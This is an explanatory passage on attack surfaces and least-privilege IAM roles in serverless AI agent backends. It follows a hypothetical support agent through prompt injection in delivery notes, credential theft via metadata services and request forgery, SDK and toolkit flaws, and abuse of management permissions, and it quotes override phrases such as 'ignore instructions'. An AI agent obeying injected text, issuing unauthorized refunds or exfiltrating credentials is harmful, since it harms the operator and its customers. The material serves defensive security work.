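# Attack surface and least-privilege IAM roles in serverless AI agent backends

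## What is a serverless agent backend, and what does its IAM role do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the model may call, such as a web request, a database query or a code runner. Many companies run their agents on serverless cloud services, where the cloud provider starts, scales and stops the servers, and the customer supplies only code and settings. A serverless agent backend is the part of the agent hosted in the cloud. It consists of the tools, the databases and files they use, and the code that passes messages to the model.

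Cloud providers control the agent's access to each of those databases and file stores through identity and access management (IAM), the system that sets which actions each identity may take on which resources. The agent's code runs under an IAM identity called the execution role, so an attacker who takes control of the agent gains some or all of the role's permissions. Security engineers try to limit the damage through least privilege, which means granting an identity only the actions and resources its job requires.

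### One request, from message to refund

A hypothetical kitchen-appliance shop runs a customer-support agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent has three tools. One reads an orders table in DynamoDB, Amazon's managed database. Another reads product manuals from S3, Amazon's file storage, which keeps files in containers called buckets. The third calls a refund function, a small separate program that pays customers back. This is an ordinary kind of agent. *microVMs*, a documentation page for AWS's agent-hosting service Bedrock AgentCore, also uses a support agent as its example, one that answers product questions, processes returns and passes hard cases to people.

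A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives an order number and asks for a refund. The shop's website forwards the message and a conversation identifier to the agent's address at AgentCore. AgentCore checks that the caller may use the agent by verifying either the request's AWS signature or a token from a login service such as Okta. If the conversation is new, AgentCore starts a fresh virtual machine containing the shop's agent code.

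The code sends the customer's message to the language model, together with a description of each tool. To look up the order, the model returns a structured request containing the name of the orders tool and the order number. The shop's code reads this request, queries the table and sends the matching row back to the model. AWS states in *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* that "the model doesn't directly call the tool". The model may then request the kettle's manual, to check the warranty terms, and then the refund function, and the code follows the same steps each time. When the model returns an answer instead of a tool request, the code passes it to the customer.

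AWS's *Client-side tool use* has sample code for this loop, with a toy tool that looks up a radio station's most popular song. In one sample, the tool's result goes back to the model in a message with the "user" role, the same role as the person's question. The result has its own label inside that message, but the model still reads it as text, which matters when an attacker can write some of it.

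Amazon also offers a server-side mode, in which its model service, Bedrock, rather than the customer's code, runs the tool. In both modes, the model only produces a request, and other software with a cloud identity acts on it. The model has no cloud permissions of its own, so the shop can grant access to the orders table only to the identity under which that software runs.

### Where the code runs

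The refund function is the simplest kind of serverless code. On Lambda, Amazon's function service, a developer writes a handler, the code that deals with one event, and connects it to a trigger such as a web request, a new file or a queued message. AWS now calls these Event Functions instead of Lambda functions. By default, each running copy handles one request at a time and stops after 15 minutes at most. The copies share no state.

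This pattern suits conversations poorly because the agent has to remember the customer's earlier messages. Managed agent runtimes keep an environment running between messages. AgentCore Runtime hosts the agent as a container, a package of code and everything it needs to run, and gives each conversation a session that ends after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total. Google renamed its equivalent from Vertex AI Agent Engine to Agent Runtime on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), so earlier security research uses the old name. Microsoft's equivalent is Foundry Agent Service.

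Lambda and AgentCore run each environment in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel, memory and file system. Amazon's microVM software, Firecracker, handles more than 15 trillion Lambda invocations a month, according to AWS (2026). If two customers chat with the support agent at the same time, their sessions run in separate microVMs. When a session ends, AgentCore destroys the microVM and clears its memory, so nothing carries over to the next customer's session.

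Since June 2026, AWS has also offered microVMs directly, as a Lambda product for applications that run code written by users or AI. An agent that writes code can run it in a code interpreter, which is a managed sandbox. AgentCore includes a code interpreter, and AWS's *Resource and session management* shows that the interpreter runs its own sessions and can have its own execution role, separate from the role of the agent that calls it.

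The microVM isolates workloads from each other, but it doesn't control what a workload is allowed to do in other cloud services. The support agent sends requests from its microVM to DynamoDB over the network, and whether DynamoDB allows them depends on the agent's IAM role.

Some agents on these platforms are no longer strictly serverless. InfoQ reported in *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) that AgentCore has a second option for agents that don't fit within the eight-hour limit. It runs them on Amazon-managed servers in the customer's own account. AWS warns in *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* that this option has a different security model, so the guarantee of one microVM per session does not apply.

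### The execution role

AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that anyone who needs it can assume. Unlike a user account, which belongs to one person and may have a password or permanent keys, a role has no such long-term credentials and gives temporary ones to whoever assumes it. AgentCore assumes the support agent's role when it starts the agent, and the microVM gets temporary credentials that the agent's code uses to sign its calls to other services.

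Two kinds of policy define the role. The trust policy determines who may assume it. The example in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lets only the AgentCore service assume the role, and only when the request concerns an AgentCore resource in the customer's own account and region. Those conditions are meant to prevent a confused deputy attack, in which an outsider tricks a program with legitimate authority into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. AgentCore serves many customers, so without the conditions someone with another AWS account might get it to assume the shop's role.

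The permission policy sets out what the holder of the role may do. It consists of statements, and the statement that lets the support agent read manuals could look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-shop-manuals/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-1" }
  }
}
```

- `Effect` is either Allow or Deny. A role starts with no permissions, so the agent can do only what some statement allows.
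- `Action` is the operation, here downloading a file from S3. Uploading, deleting and listing files are separate actions, and this statement grants none of them.
- `Resource` identifies what the action applies to, in Amazon's standard format for resource names. The asterisk is a wildcard. It matches every file in the manuals bucket and nothing in any other bucket.
- `Condition` adds a further test. The permission holds only for requests to Amazon's Northern Virginia region.

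AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a very similar statement as its example of properly scoped permissions, but adds `s3:PutObject`, which uploads files. That would be too broad for the support agent, because an attacker who gained the upload permission could rewrite the manuals, and the model would read the altered text in later conversations with other customers.

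The rest of the role follows the same pattern. Amazon's published policy for AgentCore grants the permissions the platform needs to fetch the container image, write logs, traces and metrics, obtain access tokens and call a model. The shop adds permission to read the orders table, download manuals and invoke the refund function. The refund function runs under a second execution role, which lets it record refunds and contact the payment system. The agent's role can call the function but has none of those payment permissions.

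Customers can now put off writing a role's permissions. On August 12, 2026, AWS (2026) released role manager, which creates roles automatically when a customer sets up a supported service in the web console. It is on by default in accounts that customers open through what AWS calls its new AWS experience. AWS explains on its security blog that it cannot know which services a customer's code will call, so role manager gives a new Lambda function the ready-made policy PowerUserAccess. This policy allows access to nearly every AWS service but not the management of IAM, organizations and account settings. AWS advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow the roles before a workload goes live. If the shop had created its refund function this way and never narrowed the role, the function could delete the entire orders table.

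### The same thing on Google Cloud and Azure

The word "role" has a different meaning on Google Cloud and Azure, where it refers to a bundle of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity. That identity corresponds to an AWS execution role.

Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes three identities that an agent on Agent Runtime can use. The default is a service account that Google manages and that other agents in the same project share. The customer can instead supply its own service account. Google recommends the third option, agent identity, which belongs to a single agent. An agent identity starts with permission to write logs, call models and reach the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes, and the customer grants anything further. Because the recommended option is not the default, a team that follows a quick deployment recipe may well end up with the shared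 account.

On Azure, a container can have a managed identity that Azure creates and deletes with the container, as Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* describes. Foundry adds identities specifically for agents. An administrator grants an agent identity a role at a given scope, such as read access to a single storage account. When the agent uses a tool that supports this kind of authentication, Foundry obtains a token for the one service the tool needs, so a token for Azure Storage does not work for Cosmos DB.

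According to Microsoft's documentation, unpublished agents in the same Foundry project share one identity, and an agent gets its own when its developer publishes it. Microsoft (2026) made a broader claim in its April announcement, that every agent gets its own identity and that shared service accounts are over. Permissions don't carry over when an agent is published, so the developer has to grant them again, which is inconvenient but gives the developer a chance to leave some out.

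### What the cloud checks

When the support agent requests an order from DynamoDB, AWS gathers facts about the request and compares them with the policies. AWS's *Processing the request context* lists these facts as the identity that sent the request, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as a table name, and data about the circumstances such as the network address and the time of day. They don't include the reason for the request, so AWS receives the same call from the same role whether the model requested the lookup because a customer's kettle was cracked or because an attacker's text told it to.

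IAM policies also cannot check much of a request's content. AWS notes that a policy can test which encryption method a request specifies but cannot inspect a file's contents or size. Similarly, IAM can control whether the agent may call the refund function, but it cannot distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one. To cap refunds, the shop has to write the limit into the function.

### Three degrees of compromise

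Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type it into the support chat or hide it in something the model will read later, such as the delivery note on an order or a manual from an outside manufacturer. AWS's *Security and governance* gives the example of a message that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and ask the user for a credit card number. No IAM policy could stop this attack, because the model doesn't need a cloud service to ask a question.

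Prompt injection is one way to compromise an agent. An agent is compromised when an attacker has full or partial control of its actions, code or credentials. How much the attacker can do depends on which of these they control.

An attacker who steers the model influences which tool requests it makes, but the shop's own code still carries them out. The attacker can get a refund for a kettle that never broke if the refund function does not check, but cannot delete the orders table because no tool does that. In an example from Amazon's guidance, an agent's policy lets it invoke an order-status function and no other internal tool, so someone who steered that agent could misuse order lookups and little else. The support agent is necessarily in the position of the confused deputy, because a public agent that does anything useful has more authority than the people it talks to. Amazon advises that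 an execution role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it, but the shop's customers have no AWS permissions at all.

An attacker may be able to run code in the runtime through a tool that executes commands or a flaw in a software library that the agent uses. The attacker then no longer needs the model or the tools. Suppose the orders tool's code accepts one order number at a time and confirms that the order belongs to the customer in the chat. The agent's role can read the whole table, because the agent serves every customer, and any code inside the microVM can obtain the role's credentials. An attacker running code there can skip the tool, query the table directly and read everyone's orders. If the code runs in a separate code interpreter, the attacker can instead obtain the credentials of the interpreter's role, which may be narrower or broader than the agent's.

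An attacker who copies the temporary credentials out of the microVM can use them from another computer. They still carry the role's permissions, and they work until they expire, even if AgentCore ends the session and destroys the microVM.

A detection rule from the security company Elastic, reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, can help detect this last kind of theft. It raises an alert when an AgentCore role calls an AWS service it has not called before. Agents normally call only a few services for models, sessions and logs, so a sudden call to the secrets store suggests that someone has stolen the credentials. The rule would miss a thief who used the support agent's credentials only to copy the orders table, because the agent already calls DynamoDB all day.

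Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes tokens that are tied to a certificate and work only from the runtime they belong to, so a stolen copy is useless on another machine. This protection comes with agent identity and covers only credentials that leave the runtime. It does not stop a steered model or an attacker's code inside the runtime, because the tokens are valid there.

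### Who secures what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model. For Lambda, AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the infrastructure, operating system and application platform to Amazon, and the code and IAM settings to the customer. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* gives a more detailed division for agents. Amazon handles the hardware, isolation between microVMs, network infrastructure and kernel patches. The customer handles the agent's code and its dependencies, container image updates, network settings, IAM policies and the prevention of prompt injection.

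All three degrees of compromise can occur even when Amazon fully meets its security responsibilities. The attacker who steers the support agent never leaves the microVM that Amazon assigned to the conversation, and the attacker with stolen credentials sends requests with valid signatures.

AgentCore isolates sessions from each other but does not track which session belongs to which person, so the shop's website must do that. If the website accepts any session identifier a browser sends, a customer who learns someone else's identifier can join that person's conversation, even when each microVM is correctly isolated from the others.

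## Why does a serverless agent backend give attackers so many ways in?

The session identifier in a customer's browser is part of the agent's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can supply input, run code or call an interface. A serverless backend has many such points because it consists of separate services that pass data to each other. Some of these points come with serverless computing, and others come with the agent wherever the shop runs it.

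### The same agent on one server

Suppose the shop had rented a single server and installed everything there. One program receives the chat messages, calls the model, queries a database on the same disk, opens manuals from a folder and sends refunds to the payment system. An attacker can try the website, the administrators' remote login or an unpatched flaw in the operating system. The server runs for months, so malware may remain on it for months. An attacker who controls the program has access to the orders, the manuals and the payment password all at once.

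Serverless hosting removes much of this. According to the O'Reilly book chapter *Diving Deeper into Serverless Security Threats and Risks*, the provider installs security updates automatically, and each function runs briefly and in isolation, which limits how far a breach can spread. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, applies its 2017 Top 10 to serverless applications in a preliminary guide, which notes that system logs and password files are less of a concern for the customer because they now belong to the provider. Short lifetimes protect agents less than functions, since an AgentCore session can last eight hours.

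A serverless backend changes the effect of some old attacks. A flood of requests could knock the single server offline, but a serverless backend starts more copies, and the shop pays for them. O'Reilly calls this "denial of wallet" and warns that it matters for generative AI because providers charge by the amount of text a model processes.

O'Reilly concludes that short-lived functions significantly reduce the attack surface, while OWASP concludes that serverless increases it. Their conclusions differ because O'Reilly considers what an intruder can do inside one function, and OWASP counts the places input can come from.

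On the single server, looking up an order and paying a refund are two steps in one program. On AWS they are separate services, and the shop has to decide who may call each one. According to OWASP, a serverless application can have hundreds of functions, each with its own access settings. O'Reilly adds that developers who learned on ordinary web frameworks are used to ready-made login and permission checks, and often lack the experience to build them across a distributed system. The split can improve security by keeping payment permissions out of the agent's role, but only if the shop sets the roles up well.

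### Event data

A conventional web application gets most of its input through its web interface, so developers can concentrate their checks there. OWASP says 99% of possible malicious input arrives this way, though it gives no source for the figure. A serverless function can also start when someone uploads a file, a message joins a queue, a database row changes or an email arrives. The function receives a description of the event, and an attacker who caused the event may have written parts of that description. Security engineers call an attack through those parts event-data injection. It ranks first in the Cloud Security Alliance's 2019 list, *The 12 Most Critical Risks for Serverless Applications*.

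A small improvement might give the support agent such an entry point. Suppose customers can upload photos of damaged goods to an S3 bucket, and each upload starts a Lambda function that shrinks the picture. OWASP describes an attack on a similar function, which inserted the uploaded file's name into a system command without checking it properly. An attacker with only a normal user's upload access could hide a command in the name. The function ran the command under its own execution role and sent the attacker part of its source code, which contained keys to the company's management account on AWS.

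In another of OWASP's examples, a company lets managers approve code changes by replying to an email, and the reply triggers a function with permission to approve them. An attacker who learns the address and the expected format can send a well-formed approval email. The function treats it as a manager's decision and approves the change with its own permissions, so the attacker may get a backdoor into the company's software without logging in to anything.

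The customer can put a firewall in front of a website, but OWASP notes that there is nowhere to put one between an email or a database change and the function it triggers. The function has to check the data itself. However, attackers cannot scan serverless interfaces as easily as ordinary web applications, and a function triggered by an internal event sends them no reply, so they may not know it exists.

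### Tool inputs and the AgentCore SDK flaws

The values a model passes to a tool can come from a customer's message or a document the model has just read. If the tool's code assumes these values are safe, an attacker who influences the model can attack the tool.

Amazon's software development kit (SDK) for AgentCore is a Python library that includes a helper for installing extra packages in a code interpreter. An agent that analyzes a spreadsheet might use it to add a charting package. The helper inserted the package's name into an installation command, which the interpreter passed to a shell, the program that runs text commands. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found that an attacker could use a specially written package name to make the shell run a command of their choice.

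AWS needed two attempts to fix the flaw, according to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). The original helper rejected names that contained characters on an incomplete list. In April 2026 AWS replaced the list with a rule for what a valid name looks like, but Garcia then found a name that satisfied the rule and still ran a command. In July AWS tightened the rule and made the helper quote each name, so that the shell treats it as text. Customers who promptly installed the April version were therefore still vulnerable until July.

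AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), the bulletin on the original flaw, covers SDK versions from 1.1.3 up to but not including 1.6.1. According to the bulletin, a crafted name could make the helper fetch packages from an attacker's server or expose files in the sandbox, which is a somewhat different emphasis from BeyondTrust's account. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covers every version before 1.18.1 and confirms that an attacker could run arbitrary commands in the sandbox. AWS scored the severity of both flaws at 7.3 out of 10 under one version of the standard scale and 8.4 under a newer one. BeyondTrust published its findings on September 28, two months after the final fix.

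The attacker needed no permission to edit the agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports that stealing credentials required three things: attacker input that reached the package helper, a vulnerable SDK version, and a code interpreter with an execution role. The input could come from a user who named a package, untrusted content that the agent processed, or a list of required packages in someone else's code repository. AWS's July bulletin describes the attacker as an authenticated user, which fits someone typing a package name better than a stranger planting one in a repository.

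Amazon's isolation between microVMs held throughout, so what the attacker could do outside the sandbox depended on the interpreter's role.

For customers who can't upgrade, AWS advises against passing the helper any untrusted or "model-generated" input. Applications that have to accept package names should check them against strict naming rules. This check stops injected commands but not harmful packages, which can have valid names. The June bulletin recommended a stronger safeguard, a fixed list of approved packages in the application's code.

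### What the model changes

The July fix worked because a shell has a way to mark text as data. Databases have one too. With a parameterized query, the shop can pass an order number separately from the command, and the database will never run the number as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He expects that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can database injection.

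The delivery note on an order shows why this defeats ordinary input checks. In a program without a model, the note is text for a courier, and the shop only has to limit its length and display it safely. In the support agent, the orders tool returns the note with the rest of the row. If the note contains an instruction to refund the order, the model may request a refund. The note passes the shop's checks because customers may write anything there, and the refund request passes because the model has filled in a real order number in the correct format. The agent's role then allows it to call the refund function, and the function's own role allows it to pay out the money.

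AWS suggests using a Lambda function to search prompts for phrases such as "ignore instructions" and to reject, rewrite or flag those prompts before they reach the model. David C warns against relying on such a filter, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that checks only customers' chat messages would also miss the delivery note, which reaches the model through a tool. The filter therefore cannot be the main defense, though it may still catch clumsy attempts.

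The shop could also tell the model in its standing instructions never to obey delivery notes. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the security training organization SANS regard such instructions as suggestions and recommend denying access by default instead.

David C advises assuming that the model can be fooled and limiting its actions with ordinary code. He writes that, in the worst case, prompt injection has the same effect as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He repeats a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

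AgentCore doesn't apply this rule automatically. AWS says that the execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and that the runtime's settings can't narrow them for a single request. The agent therefore handles messages from an anonymous customer and from the shop's manager with the same permissions, unless the shop's code obtains more restricted temporary credentials for each message.

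Long-term memory gives attackers another way in, because the agent's code adds text saved from one conversation to the prompt in a later one. That text can influence the model while the agent acts under its usual role, even though AgentCore destroyed the original conversation's microVM.

### Packages and build files

An attacker can also get code into the agent before it starts, through the public packages that make up most of the software in its container. This would be true on the single server as well.

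In November 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, on the public Python package site PyPI. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* identifies them as versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. The malicious code ran when Python started, and it stole access tokens for Azure and for two services that build and deploy software, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. The attackers didn't need access to a victim's cloud account or influence over a model, because the victim installed the code. What they could do next depended on the identity of the machine that installed the package, and a build system's identity may have permission to deploy new versions of many applications.

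Serverless deployment adds steps between the developer's computer and the running agent, and an attacker can interfere with those too. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore helps developers package and deploy an agent using an S3 bucket. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), the toolkit failed to verify who owned the bucket, so a remote attacker could inject code during the build that would later run in AgentCore Runtime.

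The bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker would come to own the bucket. *CVE-2026-4269* (NVD, 2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw under both unverified ownership and predictable identifiers. According to *CVE-2026-4269* (CVE Reports, 2026), the toolkit used predictable bucket names, so an attacker would likely register the name first and wait for the victim's toolkit to use the bucket.

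The attacker needed no permissions in the victim's AWS account, but the victim had to take part, presumably by running a build. *Missing S3 Ownership Verification in Bedrock AgentCore Toolkit*, from stack.watch, rates the attack as highly complex to carry out. The flaw, fixed in version 0.1.13, affected only customers who built earlier versions of the toolkit after September 24, 2025. If the support agent had gone through such a build, the attacker's code would have run under the agent's execution role, with access to the whole orders table.

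Even a text field in an agent's settings can become code. AWS has a command-line tool that imports an existing Bedrock agent and generates Python source code for it. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) reports that the tool didn't handle quotation marks correctly when it copied the field that describes how agents should work together into the source file. Someone who could already log in to the same AWS account could put Python code in that field. If a colleague then imported the agent, the code would run with the permissions of the user or service that ran the generated file.

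### Management interfaces

People and programs create, edit and invoke agents through a cloud provider's management interfaces, whose closest equivalent on the single server is the administrators' remote login. On AWS, each of these operations requires a separate IAM permission, and anyone who has it can perform the operation over the internet unless the customer adds restrictions. An attacker usually gets such a permission by stealing an employee's credentials or taking over another workload in the account.

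BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examines one of the most powerful of these permissions, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`. It lets the caller run shell commands inside an agent's microVM as root, the account with full control of the machine. The commands run alongside the agent's program, so the model never receives them and the shop's guardrails never check them. The commands can also use the agent's execution role, regardless of the caller's own permissions. An employee who is allowed to run commands in the support agent but not to read customer orders could therefore use that role to read them.

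The method works only on agents that verify callers through IAM. Agents that require a token from a login service reject the call. AWS recommends withholding the permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly, but a wildcard policy that allows every AgentCore action also grants it. An attacker with more permissions can create a new agent and give it a more powerful role than any existing agent has.

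Code interpreters have a similar weakness. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* points out that anyone with the right IAM permissions can send code to an interpreter without going through the agent, and that the code can use the interpreter's role.

These permissions work as Amazon designed them, but AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a bug in AgentCore's harness, a ready-made version of the loop that passes messages between the model and its tools. An authenticated caller could send a message that already contained a tool request, and the loop could run the tool without calling the model. The caller could use only the tools that the customer had configured. For the support agent, those tools would include refunds, and any rule that existed only in the model's instructions would not have blocked them.

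The security company XM Cyber looked at management permissions across Bedrock, including Amazon's older service for building agents. In March 2026, its researcher Eli Shparaga described eight attack paths in an article for The Hacker News (2026). XM Cyber says it validated all eight, but the article reports no real break-ins that used them. In every case, the attacker already has some access to the victim's AWS account.

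| What the attacker targets | Access the attacker needs first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of model use | `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, or permission to read or delete the logs | The attacker receives copies of all later prompts, reads old ones or erases evidence |
| Documents behind a knowledge base | `s3:GetObject`, or permission to retrieve and decrypt a stored secret | The attacker reads the files without using the model, or steals the login for a connected service such as SharePoint |
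| The knowledge base's search database | Access to its stored credentials through `bedrock:GetKnowledgeBase`, and a network connection to it | The attacker gains full control of the indexed data |
| An agent's settings | `bedrock:UpdateAgent` or `bedrock:CreateAgent`; adding a tool also takes `bedrock:CreateAgentActionGroup` | The attacker rewrites the agent's instructions or attaches a malicious tool |
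| The code behind an agent's tools | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`, or `lambda:PublishLayer` for shared libraries | The attacker's code runs when the agent uses the tool |
| A flow, which is a fixed sequence of steps around a model | `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | The attacker copies data out, bypasses an authorization check or substitutes an encryption key |
| Guardrails, which filter input and output | `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | The attacker weakens or removes the filters |
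| Shared prompt templates | `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | The attacker changes the instructions of every application that uses the template |

AWS cannot fix these paths with a patch, because each permission does what its name suggests, so customers have to control who holds these permissions. Some are more powerful than Shparaga implies by writing that every path starts with a "low-level permission". Permission to replace the code behind a live tool is close to full control of that tool, and a careful company would give it to few people.

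He is right on the broader point, though, that attackers go after the permissions and settings around the model and don't need to trick the model itself. An attacker who can edit the shop's refund function doesn't need permission to pay refunds, because the function's role already has it. The theft would also be hard to notice from the agent's side, since the agent would keep calling the same function in the same way. Changes to a prompt template are hard to notice too, because they take effect without a new deployment and would be missed by monitoring that looks for new versions of the application.

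Logs can expose customers' data even when nobody has tampered with the settings. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) discloses that the AgentCore SDK had been writing users' full prompts and the agent's full answers, unmasked, to the AWS customer's monitoring logs. Anyone in the shop's account with permission to read those logs could have read customers' conversations, including any order details in them, without access to the orders table.

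## How can an agent read its own credentials, code and configuration?

Any program inside the agent's microVM can obtain the execution role's credentials, and the microVM usually also contains the agent's code and settings. By contrast, an attacker needs a permission in the shop's AWS account to read the agent's logs.

The agent must be able to read its role's temporary keys because its code uses them to sign each request. Cloud providers deliver these short-lived keys to the machine while it runs, so the shop doesn't have to write permanent keys into the code, where anyone who got a copy could use them until someone noticed. The delivery system can identify the machine that requests the keys but generally not the program, so the orders tool, a malicious package and a script that the model has just written all get the same keys.

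The language model runs elsewhere and receives only the text that the agent's code sends it. It can read the credentials only if a tool fetches and returns them. An attacker who steers the model through the chat therefore has to find a tool that will do this.

### How each cloud delivers credentials

Lambda gives a function its keys as environment variables, which are named text values that the operating system keeps for a running program. AWS's *Working with Lambda environment variables* lists the role's access key, secret key and session token among the variables that Lambda sets when a function starts. Any code in the function can read them without a network request, and so can any program the function launches, because programs normally inherit these variables. Another variable gives the location of the function's code. An attacker who ran a command in the shop's refund function could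 collect both its keys and its source code.

AgentCore uses a metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where the workload gets its settings and temporary credentials. It works much like the older one on EC2, Amazon's rented servers. AWS warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get the credentials by calling this address. The warning applies to the agent runtime, the code interpreter and the managed browser, regardless of the network access the customer has chosen.

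A feature released in October 2026 can limit what those credentials can access. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a single policy can restrict each session to its own data even though all sessions share a role. The feature requires version 2 of the AgentCore platform. The shop could use it to prevent one customer's session from accessing another customer's uploaded photos. Restricting access to the orders table would take more work because its rows belong to customers, not sessions.

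Agents have less protection from each other when they run on Amazon-managed servers in the customer's account, the option for long-running work. Each session gets its own server, but several agents can share a session. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that any code on the server can read every agent's credentials. If the shop ran the support agent in the same session as an accounting agent, an attacker running code in the support agent could also use the accounting agent's role. AWS advises against putting agents that need different permissions in the same session.

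Google Cloud also uses a metadata service, and its *Introduction to service identity* describes how this works in Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers. Google's client library gets an access token from the metadata server and attaches it to each request, and IAM checks what the service account may do. Custom code can request a token from the server directly. If the developer doesn't choose a service account, Cloud Run uses a default one, which may have the Editor role, a broad permission to change most things in a project. Google blocks that automatic grant by default in organizations created after May 3, 2024, so default accounts are more likely to have the role in older organizations.

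Azure Functions, Microsoft's counterpart to Lambda, has a local address that issues tokens for the app's managed identity. Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for App Service and Azure Functions* explains that the code specifies a service, such as the Key Vault secrets store, when it requests a token. As in Foundry, each token works for only one service, but an attacker inside the app can request a token for every service the identity is allowed to use.

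Microsoft also warns that its servers cache tokens for around 24 hours and that customers cannot force a refresh. If an administrator removes a permission after an attack, the app may keep receiving tokens with that permission until the cached token expires.

### Web-request tools and the session token

Suppose the shop adds a tool that lets the support agent look up manufacturers' product pages. The model supplies an address, and the tool requests it from inside the microVM and returns the text. An attacker could get the model to supply the metadata service's address. The tool would then return the role's keys as if they were a web page, and the model might repeat them in the chat. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly.

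Amazon's defense on EC2 is IMDSv2, the second version of its metadata service, which requires a session token. A program gets the token by sending an HTTP PUT request, then includes it in an HTTP header when it sends a GET request for the credentials. The shop's tool sends only GET requests, and the attacker controls only the address, so the attacker can't obtain a token or attach one.

Code inside the microVM can send both requests, as Amazon's own software does to get the agent's keys. A shell tool can also send them, and a web-request tool can if it lets the model choose the request type and headers. Some developers allow this choice so that the agent can work with more websites.

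AgentCore's metadata service did not require a token at launch. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that the service answered plain GET requests. Unit 42 considered this a serious weakness in the runtime, which holds the agent's own program and isn't meant to run code from users. In the code interpreter, it said, the missing token only made the credentials easier to retrieve, because the interpreter is meant to run arbitrary code.

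Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. Since February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents have accepted only requests with a token. Owners of older agents have to turn on this requirement with the `requireMMDSV2` setting. According to AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, the microVM then refuses requests without a token. When Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* came out in March 2026, the web console did not show the setting, so customers had to check each agent from the command line, where a blank value means the same as "false".

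The browser and code interpreter tools still accept both kinds of request by default, except in accounts that first used AgentCore's microVMs after the February change.

Google Cloud and Azure require a header but not a separate token request. Google's header is a fixed phrase in its public documentation, so it mainly stops tools that cannot set headers. Azure's header contains a secret that the platform changes periodically and stores in an environment variable. An attacker would have to read that variable before forging the request, which is easy for code in the app but harder through a web-request tool.

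Even with the token requirement on, a web-request tool in AgentCore can be dangerous. Each runtime microVM also has a platform server that manages the session and listens on localhost, the address a machine uses for itself. AWS warns that unauthorized access to this server can give someone a shell within the session, and from there the attacker could complete both steps of the token exchange. AWS therefore advises customers to check whether their network tools can connect to localhost and to open only the ports they need. For the shop, the simplest fix is to list the manufacturers' websites in the tool's code and refuse every other address.

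A shell tool has no equivalent fix, because running commands is its whole function. If the agent doesn't need one, the shop should leave it out. AWS recommends running containers as a non-root user, which limits what an intruder can change in the microVM, but the intruder can still call the metadata service.

### Secrets and source code

Developers often put their own secrets in environment variables, alongside the variables the platform sets. The shop might store the payment system's password there for its refund function. Lambda encrypts the variables in storage but decrypts them for the function's code, so an attacker who runs code in the function can read them too. Stealing the password can be worse than stealing the role's keys, because the password may keep working for years.

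AWS recommends storing passwords and API keys in its Secrets Manager service. The refund function would then request the password when it needs it, under a permission that covers only that secret. An attacker who controls the function could still request the password, but it would no longer be in the function's settings, which other people and programs in the account may be able to read. For outside services such as Slack and GitHub, AWS recommends AgentCore Identity, which manages tokens and keys so that they don't appear in the agent's code or logs.

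The agent's code is in its container image. An attacker who can run commands in the microVM can read the code, since AWS gives such commands access to the container's entire file system. Marking a settings file as private may not help. AgentCore's persistent file systems store file permissions but don't enforce them, because the agent is the microVM's only user. Developers should assume that an intruder can read anything packed into the image, including a password left there by mistake.

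The attacker may also be able to read other applications' code. The execution role needs permission to download the agent's image from Amazon's container registry, and any code that holds the role's credentials can use that permission too. If it covers every image in the account, an attacker who controls the support agent can download the shop's other software. Unit 42 found that the roles AWS's starter toolkit created automatically granted privileges across the whole account, and AppSec Labs, a security company, lists proprietary source code among the things an agent with such a role could download. The shop can prevent this by naming only the support agent's repository in the policy's `Resource` field.

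Azure lets the customer withhold the image download permission from running code. Microsoft's *Managed identities in Azure Container Apps* describes how to assign one identity to fetch the image and set its availability to "None", so that no code in the container can get a token for it. Another setting makes an identity available only to the short program that prepares the container, not to the main application. By default, both can use every identity.

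### Logs and read-only permissions

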